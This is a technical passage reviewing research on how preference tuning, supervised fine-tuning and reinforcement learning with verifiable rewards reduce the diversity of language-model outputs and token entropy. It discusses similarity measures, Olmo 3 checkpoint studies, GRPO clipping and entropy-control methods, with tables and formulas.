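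This training signal does not favour one name over another, yet DPO made the names, cities and occupations less varied. Variety fell further when the model generated new training examples as it learned, because each round used replies that were already less varied. GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, where the model also settled on one of several equally rewarded answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used a single prompt for this task, which may have reduced variety more than ordinary training would.

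A model that favors certain answers can still be hard to predict. Before preference tuning, Llama named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. That is far too often for a randomly chosen name, but someone who always guessed Astrid would still usually be wrong.

### What a similarity score can show

For longer replies, many researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and compare the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two replies by the cosine of the angle between them:

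$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The score reflects topic, vocabulary and style as well as meaning, so two replies with a high score can still contradict each other.

*Artificial Hivemind* applied this measure to more than 70 models. It collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 replies to each from every model at temperature 1. For the 25 models in the main results, which were the largest or strongest of their families, average similarity among one model's replies to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Across all the models tested, the figure was 70%.

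The full results also allow comparisons of size. The table gives the percentage of requests on which a model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8:

| Qwen2.5 size | Percentage | Qwen3 size | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 0.6B | 56 |
| 1.5B | 42 | 1.7B | 74 |
| 3B | 55 | 4B | 88 |
| 7B | 66 | 8B | 82 |
| 14B | 69 | 14B | 83 |
| 32B | 80 | 32B | 76 |
| 72B | 74 | | |

The smallest models repeat themselves least, but repetition stops increasing with size at 4B in Qwen3 and 32B in Qwen2.5, well below the largest sizes. All the models are chat or instruction-tuned versions, so the results can't show how much of the repetition comes from preference tuning, and the paper does not establish the cause.

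It's also unclear how much repetition a score of 0.8 represents. *Artificial Hivemind* compares it with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a format. Using the original replies of 43 models, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They identified different ideas using clusters of embeddings for 50 requests, and labels from Claude Fable 5 for 15 of them.

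The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 with clusters, where 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, and 0.70 with labels, where 20% did. *Artificial Hivemind* reports 61.2% above 0.8 for ordinary pairs, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The comparison is rough because the 61.2% appears to count averages over a request's replies instead of single pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some convergence is real but that the original reference point exaggerates it.

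The higher floor also affects how to interpret the paraphrase test in *Artificial Hivemind*. The test used four GPT-4.1 paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and similarity fell only 0.04, from a within-prompt average of 0.821 to 0.781. If replies with different ideas already score about 0.70 to 0.72, that drop is between a third and two fifths of the distance from the within-prompt average to the floor. Rewording may therefore have changed the ideas more than the paper suggests, although the two studies used different requests and models.

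Labeling replies by content gives a clearer picture for one request, a metaphor about time. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that the replies fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. In 2,150 replies from the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. One answer dominates and the many alternatives are rare, so the next metaphor is easier to predict than it would be with two equal groups.

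However, replies about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a base model that matched human writing perfectly might often do so too. Without replies from people or base models for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning caused the high share of river comparisons.

### When removing bad answers looks like convergence

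Base models produce a lot of text that no one would want as a reply. It may be off topic, repetitive or in the wrong format. Most measures count these failures as variety, so any training that removes them will make the remaining replies look more alike.

Suppose a base model gives each of five good answers with probability 0.1 and each of 50 bad answers with probability 0.01. The table compares it with three possible results of tuning, all without bad answers:

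| Model | Pairwise agreement | Agreement among good answers | Different good answers in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.06 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Good answers at 0.2 each | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| One at 0.6, four at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| One at 0.9, four at 0.025 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.9 |

In the second row, agreement has more than tripled, but the balance between good answers is unchanged and ten tries produce more good answers than before. The third model concentrates more on one answer, yet it still produces slightly more good answers than the base model. A user who wants several ideas is worse off only in the last row.

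Shypula and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* when they counted variety in meaning only among replies above a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models used less varied words and sentence structures than base or supervised models but produced more variety in meaning among these good replies. The gain came from a larger number of good replies, as in the second and third rows, and the good replies were no more diverse.

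This doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues. Agreement across all replies, including bad ones, shows how likely the next reply is to match the last, and the tuned model is more consistent by that measure. Testing whether tuning suppresses good alternatives requires measuring agreement among good replies alone. Lanchantin and colleagues came close to this second test by counting only valid profiles, and DPO reduced the variety among those too.

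In *Artificial Hivemind*, some of the increase in similarity between replies from 0.5B to 7B parameters may also be due to larger models giving fewer bad replies. A 0.5B model probably misunderstands more requests and drifts off the subject more often, which makes its replies less similar. Counting the distinct acceptable replies at each size would help separate this effect from a loss of variety among acceptable replies.

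### Training that keeps the alternatives

If an objective that rewards only quality causes the narrowing among good answers, an objective that also rewards variety should prevent it. Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al.) keeps the formula of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) but changes the training pairs. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of replies, and a reward model scores them. Where ordinary DPO would contrast the best reply with the worst, the new method contrasts the most unusual of the good replies with the most typical of the poor ones. A rare good reply therefore gains probability even if a common one scored slightly higher.

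In the test with random people, this raised variety by up to 45.6% over online DPO and up to 30.07% over the starting model. Variety rose by 74.6% on a second task, in which the model listed five keywords for a story with a given title. Quality, judged by win rates, stayed similar to that of the standard methods.

A later test found that Diverse Preference Optimization can reduce accuracy. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with it as a baseline for its own method. With long reasoning on, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 75.8% to 71.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 84.9%. With reasoning off, the average rose from 62.9% to 66.2%, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell by four points. The researchers were promoting a rival method and chose the training prompts themselves.

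Their method, mode-conditioned training, uses reinforcement learning to make one model behave differently under numbered roles. A line before the user's request assigns the model a role from one to six, and the model writes one reply per role for each prompt. A reward model scores the quality of every reply. Only replies whose scores reach a threshold based on the original model's replies earn a further reward for their distance from the most similar of the other five.

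The results for Qwen3 8B are below. The first row is the average distance between embeddings of replies to open-ended requests, and the next three are quality scores on tests of creative writing and scientific ideas:

| Measure | Reasoning off: before | Reasoning off: after | Reasoning on: before | Reasoning on: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between replies | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.136 | 0.909 |
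| NoveltyBench quality | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench quality | 4.03 | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience quality | 4.25 | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.68 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 83.9 |
| Seven general benchmarks (%) | 62.9 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

With reasoning off, the model became more varied with little loss of quality. With reasoning on, variety increased much more, but the NoveltyBench score fell by almost a third and GSM8K by more than six points. The distance of 0.909 is also suspiciously high. If it is one minus the cosine, the replies had an average similarity of about 0.09, which is low for texts meant to answer the same request. The paper pairs these replies with accuracy on the general benchmarks as its measure of quality, which can't show whether the replies themselves were any good.

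Variations on the method give more direct evidence about the cause of convergence. When the researchers kept the roles but rewarded only quality, the trained model's replies were less varied than those of the original model given the same role prompts. When they rewarded only variety, the replies were the most varied of all, but accuracy fell sharply when the model answered in its roles. Both results fit the theory that the reward determines how far the answers narrow. They also show that a developer can't get useful variety by rewarding variety alone.

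Prompting can make answers more varied without retraining, as Zhang and colleagues showed by asking for several jokes at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor that most models would not produce, or told them to write as an unconventional poet, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of replies that could not be classified rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

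A model can also vary its answers across prompts while usually giving the same answer when a prompt is repeated. In one demonstration of mode-conditioned training, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model, but the requests were spread over several roles. A model could give a different shade for each role and still give the same shade every time a role is repeated.

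## Stage by stage: where open training pipelines lose variety

Checkpoints saved after each stage of training can show which stage narrowed a model's answers. If its answers become more alike from one checkpoint to the next, the training between them caused the change. Besides Olmo 3, *Represented but misread* lists OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B as models with such checkpoints.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt. Their main measure of variety is the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of two replies. They removed any written reasoning before comparing the replies.

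### Three lines of training from one base model

The checkpoints form three lineages. Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly, both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

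| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

This way of counting makes later stages look milder because they have less variety left to remove. If each of three stages halved the variety, they would remove 50, 25 and 12.5 points. Karouzos and colleagues explain DPO's small effect on Think this way. But DPO removed over a third of the variety that Instruct still had and only a little over a tenth of what Think still had, so the counting method doesn't fully explain the difference.

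Some of the variety that DPO removed from Instruct was bad writing. On one set of news articles, a judge model chose Instruct's summaries over the reference summaries 20% of the time before DPO and 95% after, while the distance between summaries fell from 0.223 to 0.075. But on summaries of Reddit posts, variety fell by a quarter with no gain in quality.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because training changed these models much less. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues also report that rewards for following instructions preserved more variety (99%) than rewards for correct maths or working code (88%). But the lead over maths depends on one programming task, on which the instruction-following model's variety doubled. Without that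 task, the model preserved 93%, slightly less than the main maths model.

All these results come from one model family at one size. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the older OLMo 2 7B with a different measure. They used a base model to calculate how surprising the last of ten replies was given the first nine, correcting for incoherent text. Variety fell at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning.

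Khoriaty and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, so the overall decline doesn't depend on the lower temperature. Karouzos and colleagues also ran the base model at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1. Compared with those, the settings shared by all models lowered its variety by 11%, far less than the 62% that Think lost in fine-tuning.

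### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to their training examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from a broader set of sources, including three generations of GPT models, and contained no long reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the spread of its examples. If a student imitates $n$ teachers equally often and matches them perfectly, the entropy of its answers to a question is at most

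$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} H_k+\log_2 n$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of teacher $k$'s answers in bits. Two teachers who always give the same answer as themselves can leave the student with at most two answers, or one bit of entropy. Eight such teachers could give it eight answers, or three bits, but only if they all disagreed. A base model learns from a far larger number of writers.

DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through reinforcement learning. A student model that learns to copy it may inherit a narrower range of answers from that training, even though the loss of variety appears at the student's fine-tuning stage.

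Nobody assigned the training data at random, and the two lineages aren't independent. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38-point loss combines Think's 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. The recovery is some of the best evidence that training data affects variety, because new examples made a narrowed model more varied. But those examples also covered other tasks and left out the reasoning, so the number of teachers may not be the cause.

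Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more variety than Instruct in fine-tuning on all 15 tasks, but their figures show Instruct losing more on two of them. Both lineages ended with about the same variety, and the researchers conclude that the data affected when variety disappeared more than how much remained.

To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on different examples and keep everything else the same. Adding more model families wouldn't by itself separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, uses base, fine-tuned and preference- or reward-trained checkpoints from seven lineages, but each lineage has its own training examples.

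### Switching off the reasoning

Think's reply format could also have narrowed its answers, for instance if long reasoning always led it to the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer at once. Its accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on geometry problems.

They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their figures show that it did on all three summarization tasks. On Reddit posts, the distance between summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323. The summaries also got much worse, with the share that the judge preferred to the reference falling from 38% to 12.5%, so much of the added variety may consist of failures. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

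A user therefore can't restore useful variety by switching off the reasoning. Training on long reasoning may still have contributed to the loss, since the weights had already changed. The researchers compared only final answers, so they may have missed variety in how the model reached them.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, as the comparisons of tuned and untuned models showed. To separate this effect from a real narrowing of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured distances among all replies and then among correct replies only, on six tasks with checkable answers. The last column below divides the fall among correct replies by the fall among all replies, using their figures for the base model and the final Instruct model:

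| Task | All replies: base | All replies: Instruct | Correct replies: base | Correct replies: Instruct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
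| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. On IFEval, hardly any of it consisted of errors. (The paper's text puts real narrowing on MBPP at 38%, which looks like the share due to removed errors.)

These shares are approximate because they can be calculated only for questions with at least two correct replies. The base model's figure therefore covers mostly easy questions, while Instruct's includes harder ones. If harder questions allow more varied solutions, the table understates the loss of variety.

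On the maths tasks, "real narrowing" does not affect how often the answers agree. All correct replies to a GSM8K question give the same number, so they can differ only in their working or wording. Agreement across repeated samples rises on these questions when the model makes fewer errors or when its remaining errors become more alike.

The gain from majority voting better indicates how much the answers themselves varied. Voting among 16 replies raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Much of that difference arises because Think was already more accurate and had less room to improve. But on algebra, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%, and voting added 15 points for RL-Zero but only 7 for Think. This suggests that Think's answers to each question varied less, whether they were right or wrong.

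### More varied words, less varied meaning

Post-training often made the replies more varied in vocabulary but more similar in meaning. For stories written from a prompt, the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

The measure counts distinct phrases across all 16 replies, so a model can score high by telling much the same story in different words. The base model's low score may also come from repetition within a story, since a reply that keeps repeating one sentence lowers the score even if every story has a different plot. At temperature 1, where such loops are usually rarer, the base model scored higher, at 0.36.

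Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to score whether replies contradict each other. A score of 0 means they imply each other, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think's embedding distance was 78% below the base model's, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Instruct's score fell to 0.95.

The researchers can't tell whether Think was expressing several legitimate views or contradicting itself. The classifier may also exaggerate the conflict, because it compares long replies by matching their sentences in order. Still, a 78% fall in embedding distance doesn't mean a 78% fall in disagreement. Measuring disagreement would require labelling the stance each reply takes.

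### When the context asks for a different answer

A model should give the same answer when a question is paraphrased, but change its answer when a user asks for another point of view. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) tested whether training that narrows a model's usual answers also makes it ignore such requests. They chose the training signal themselves instead of comparing released checkpoints.

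The questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They cover six cultural dimensions, each with two opposing sides. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 runs per model and method. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tested DPO on the GPT model and RLHF on Llama.

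They then asked new questions in three ways. A neutral prompt showed the model's default, a second prompt told it to decide according to one side's principle, and a third asked which option expressed that principle. In the last two tests, a question counted only if the model chose correctly for both sides. The results for Llama after supervised fine-tuning, in percent of questions, were:

| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
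|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side by default | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows either side when told to | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognizes both sides' answers | 76 | 11 | 94 |

After one-sided training, the model almost always chose the same option whatever the instruction. Its answers became easier to predict, but only because it ignored information that should have changed them. The default figure records which option was more probable, not by how much, so it doesn't show how often repeated samples would agree.

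Context had more influence when the model answered in its own words. When it was asked for the untrained side, its replies fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully supports the requested side, so the model could still argue for a position it would no longer pick from a list.

The RLHF runs also test the prediction that training turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity. With the weakest KL penalty, the model preferred the majority's side on 93% of questions when 75% of the preference labels favoured it, and on 92% when the labels were unanimous. With a 55/45 split, it did so on 70%. The formula predicts near-complete dominance for that split too, but the reward models had barely learned which side had the majority.

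Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their training was far more one-sided than a commercial developer's usually is. Some trained models also gave almost no probability to the letters A and B, which the test used to score their choices. But the loss was just as severe in the six Llama runs that kept at least 80% of their probability on the letters, so it doesn't depend on those models.

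The researchers then trained the narrowed Llama models further, only on recognizing which answer belonged to which side (last column of the table). The models followed instructions again and mostly kept their trained default. This suggests that they had stopped recognizing the other side's answer rather than refusing to give it, although the recognition prompts closely resembled the test instructions. A smaller experiment with political survey questions fits this explanation less well. One-sided training raised recognition from 13% to 33%, but the share of questions on which the model followed instructions for both sides fell from 46% to 31%.

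## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: measurements of falling entropy

The Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the variety among their replies. Yet researchers often see token entropy fall almost to zero during RLVR. Both results can be true because the distance between two replies is a different quantity from the entropy of their tokens, and because the fall in entropy depends heavily on the training setup.

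### One training step

Suppose a model is learning from a maths problem. It first writes a group of replies, for example eight, at temperature 1. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, then computes an advantage for each reply, which measures how far its reward $r$ is above or below the group average:

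$$A=\frac{r-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

If six of the eight replies are right, each right reply has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If only two are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so a right reply has a larger advantage when right replies are rarer. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make tokens in replies with positive advantages more likely and tokens in replies with negative advantages less likely. All tokens in a reply share the same advantage, whether they belong to the step that solved the problem or to filler.

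When all eight replies to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, no reply beats the average, so the problem has no effect on the model. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight right in about two thirds of its groups. The training pressure toward the right answer therefore fades before the model becomes perfectly consistent.

### Which updates lower entropy

Consider a point in a reply where three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. Changing the score of a single token by 0.1 changes the entropy by these amounts:

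| Token | Score raised by 0.1 | Score lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.7) | −0.031 | +0.031 |
| Rare (0.1) | +0.015 | −0.015 |

Rewarding a token lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises the entropy if it is below. In this example, that threshold is about 0.45. Penalizing a rare token also lowers the entropy, because its probability moves to the other tokens.

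The general formula appears in work by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. For small changes $\Delta z_i$ in the token scores,

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i)$$

where each token counts in proportion to its probability $p_i$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, $\Delta z_i=\eta\,p_iA_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_i$ is the token's advantage. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the likely tokens are also the ones with high advantages.

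*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of models in training, and the first formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. The predictions used the actual changes in the scores, so the result mostly confirms that the approximation is accurate and doesn't explain why training changed the scores. The second formula offers an explanation, but like the earlier calculation with two correct answers, it doesn't account for the shared weights of a real model.

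Cui and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole reply as a single choice. The covariance was large early in training, when entropy fell quickly, and smaller but still positive later, when entropy fell more slowly. This would be expected if a base model's more probable replies also tend to be right. The covariance was higher on easy problems, which suggests that answers narrow fastest where the model already does well.

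When the unlikely replies earn the reward instead, entropy rises, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out.

### Entropy and accuracy in eleven base models

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. After 800 updates, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

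Within each run, a simple curve linked accuracy $R$ to the average token entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. We can read $e^H$ as an effective number of choices per token, since $n$ equally likely tokens have an entropy of $\ln n$. Accuracy then rises linearly as the number of choices falls toward one, up to a maximum of $b-a$.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve for one model. The curve's constants also changed smoothly with size within the Qwen2.5 family, which would let a developer estimate them for a large model from smaller ones.

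Cui and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade of entropy for reward, but a fitted curve can't show that accuracy rises because entropy falls. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also say that the pattern may not be universal, since researchers who used other models or training data saw different ones. And $b-a$ is a limit only for training that leaves entropy uncontrolled. (Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything its base model could not do is a separate dispute.)

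### Gains without the fall

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model has to lose entropy to become more accurate. To keep entropy up while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, they added a reward for entropy whenever it dropped below its level before training.

Training that kept entropy high raised the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 20.4% to 45.4%. Ordinary training raised it to 45.0%, while entropy collapsed to 0.018, so the loss of entropy was unnecessary for the gain in maths. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unlike the training data, ordinary training reached 12.4% and the high-entropy version only 6.3%. Across all runs, lower entropy went with higher accuracy on LiveCodeBench, but the link was weak on most other benchmarks.

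Jin and colleagues also found that entropy collapse went together with poorer calibration. Before training, the model generally gave its correct replies a higher probability per token than its incorrect ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence in a reply became a weaker sign that the reply was right, much as GPT-4's confidence did after post-training. Adding a penalty on entropy made overconfidence worse, and adding a reward for entropy reduced it. Confidence here is measured by the probability of a text, not by how often repeated samples reach the same answer.

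They trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens appear most often in the sampled replies, so when those replies have a positive advantage, training makes the likely tokens even likelier. A negative advantage makes them less likely. This argument is incomplete because, if every reply had the same positive advantage, a token's probability would rise when the model sampled it and fall when the model sampled another, and these changes would cancel on average. The experiment is more convincing, since entropy fell to 0.015, the lowest of any run, with only positive advantages and rose to 0.884 with only negative ones.

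### How the recipe changes the outcome

GRPO typically makes several updates from one batch of replies. To stop the model from moving too far, the algorithm uses clipping, which ignores any further push on a token once its probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%. Under a 20% limit, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining at about 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit, which would be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back rare tokens that led to success. The lower limit keeps rare tokens that led to failure from disappearing.

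The table shows what happened when Jin and colleagues changed these limits or used other controls:

| Training | Token entropy | Accuracy on five maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, both limits at 20% | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Upper limit at 28% | 0.539 | 44.0 |
| Lower limit at 28% | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Lower limit at 12% | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0 |
| Reward for entropy when it drops | 0.309 | 45.4 |
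| Only positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Only negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 |

Entropy differs by a factor of 60 between these runs, while accuracy differs by about three points. The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. Ordinary GRPO ended at an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch instead of four.

The lower limit had a larger effect in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). Entropy rose throughout training with the limit at 10% and fell toward zero at 20% or more. Accuracy was worse at both extremes. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* also recommends a tighter lower limit to prevent collapse. However, Jin and colleagues' limit of 12% helped only slightly, so a setting that works in one training run may not work in another.

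The standard remedies for falling entropy worked poorly in Cui and colleagues' tests. A small reward for entropy did almost nothing, a large one made entropy rise uncontrollably, and an intermediate one kept it stable without improving accuracy. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy but reduced accuracy.

They had more success by restricting a few influential tokens. At the start of training, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of each update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. It raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. In Jin and colleagues' tests, KL-Cov scored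 43.5%, slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

Neither method is guaranteed to prevent collapse. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the MATH-500 score of a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its replies continued to the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a run in which Clip-Cov helped at first but the replies later became too short. It concludes that the method slows collapse but does not always prevent it.

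### What the average conceals

Average token entropy can fall even if the model becomes no more certain in any kind of reply. Let $p$ be the share of replies that are right. For one problem, the average is

$$H_{\text{token}}=p\,H_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a model's correct answers have an average token entropy of 0.2 and its wrong answers 0.6. If the model is right half the time, its overall average is 0.40. If training makes it right 90% of the time without changing either of those averages, the overall average falls to 0.24. This 40% drop comes entirely from the model making fewer mistakes, but it could be mistaken for a loss of variety.

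Yu and colleagues separated these effects in Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 7B parameters, each trained with six versions of RLVR. Wrong replies had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models. The difference remained when they compared right and wrong replies to the same problems, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models. Part of the fall in entropy during training may therefore come from the models making fewer errors.

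Entropy among correct responses can fall because the model stops using some ways of solving a problem or because it words the same solution more uniformly. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy over strategies. Every trained model had a lower effective number than its base model, but kept between 84% and nearly 100% of the base model's value. GTPO, a version of RLVR, drove token entropy close to zero early in training but still kept 84% at 3B and 86% at 7B, so a model with near-zero token entropy could still solve a problem in more than one way.

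These figures come from one run per configuration in one model family, and a language model judged whether the solutions were valid. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how much variety in wording disappeared, so their results don't show how much of the fall that loss explains.

How often repeated answers agree depends more on why entropy fell than on how far it fell. When a problem has one correct answer, as with Olmo 3's maths replies, losing variety in strategies or wording doesn't change how often the answers agree. Agreement rises only if the model makes fewer mistakes or its mistakes become more similar.

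### Does the narrowing extend to other wordings?

Jin and colleagues found that training on maths also lowered entropy on unrelated prompts, though by less. But a model can become more certain of its answer to each of two wordings of a question and still answer them differently, as the earlier example showed. In theory, rewarding the correct answer should make the two answers agree, at least on questions like those in the training data.

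de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, offer some indirect evidence. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, and the researchers altered standard stories that test it. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself when asked why.

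On 14 questions about altered stories, Claude scored 71% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. The whole difference comes from six questions that earned half marks without reasoning and full marks with it. The scoring also differed, because the researchers asked only the version without reasoning to explain its answers afterwards, and its mark could change if it revised an answer. Both versions scored zero on four questions, two of which involved seeing into a transparent container.

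de Haan and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models more robust to changes in the prompt, and suggest that narrower reasoning may be a strength. Their comparison can't establish this, because both versions of Claude had the same training and differed only in whether they reasoned before answering. The researchers acknowledge that they had no base model to compare. The altered stories also aren't paraphrases. A change such as making a container transparent can change the right answer, so a model that gave the same answer as before would be wrong.

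By contrast, when Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but could make the written reasoning less reliable and less robust to changes in context. They also tested five models that had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same 7B Qwen vision-language model. Putting a caption that suggested a wrong answer before the question lowered accuracy substantially, and adding that the caption might be wrong restored some of it.

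The five models also differed in how certain they were of their answers. On one benchmark, the entropy of the answer tokens was 0.00002 for Vision-R1 and 10.8 for SpaceR, although their accuracies were 54% and 57%. Vision-R1's entropy was measured after it had written its reasoning, and it rose to 0.10 when the researchers suppressed the reasoning. The low figure therefore doesn't establish that the model usually gives the same answer across runs, because a model can be certain at the end of every run and still reach different answers if its reasoning varies.

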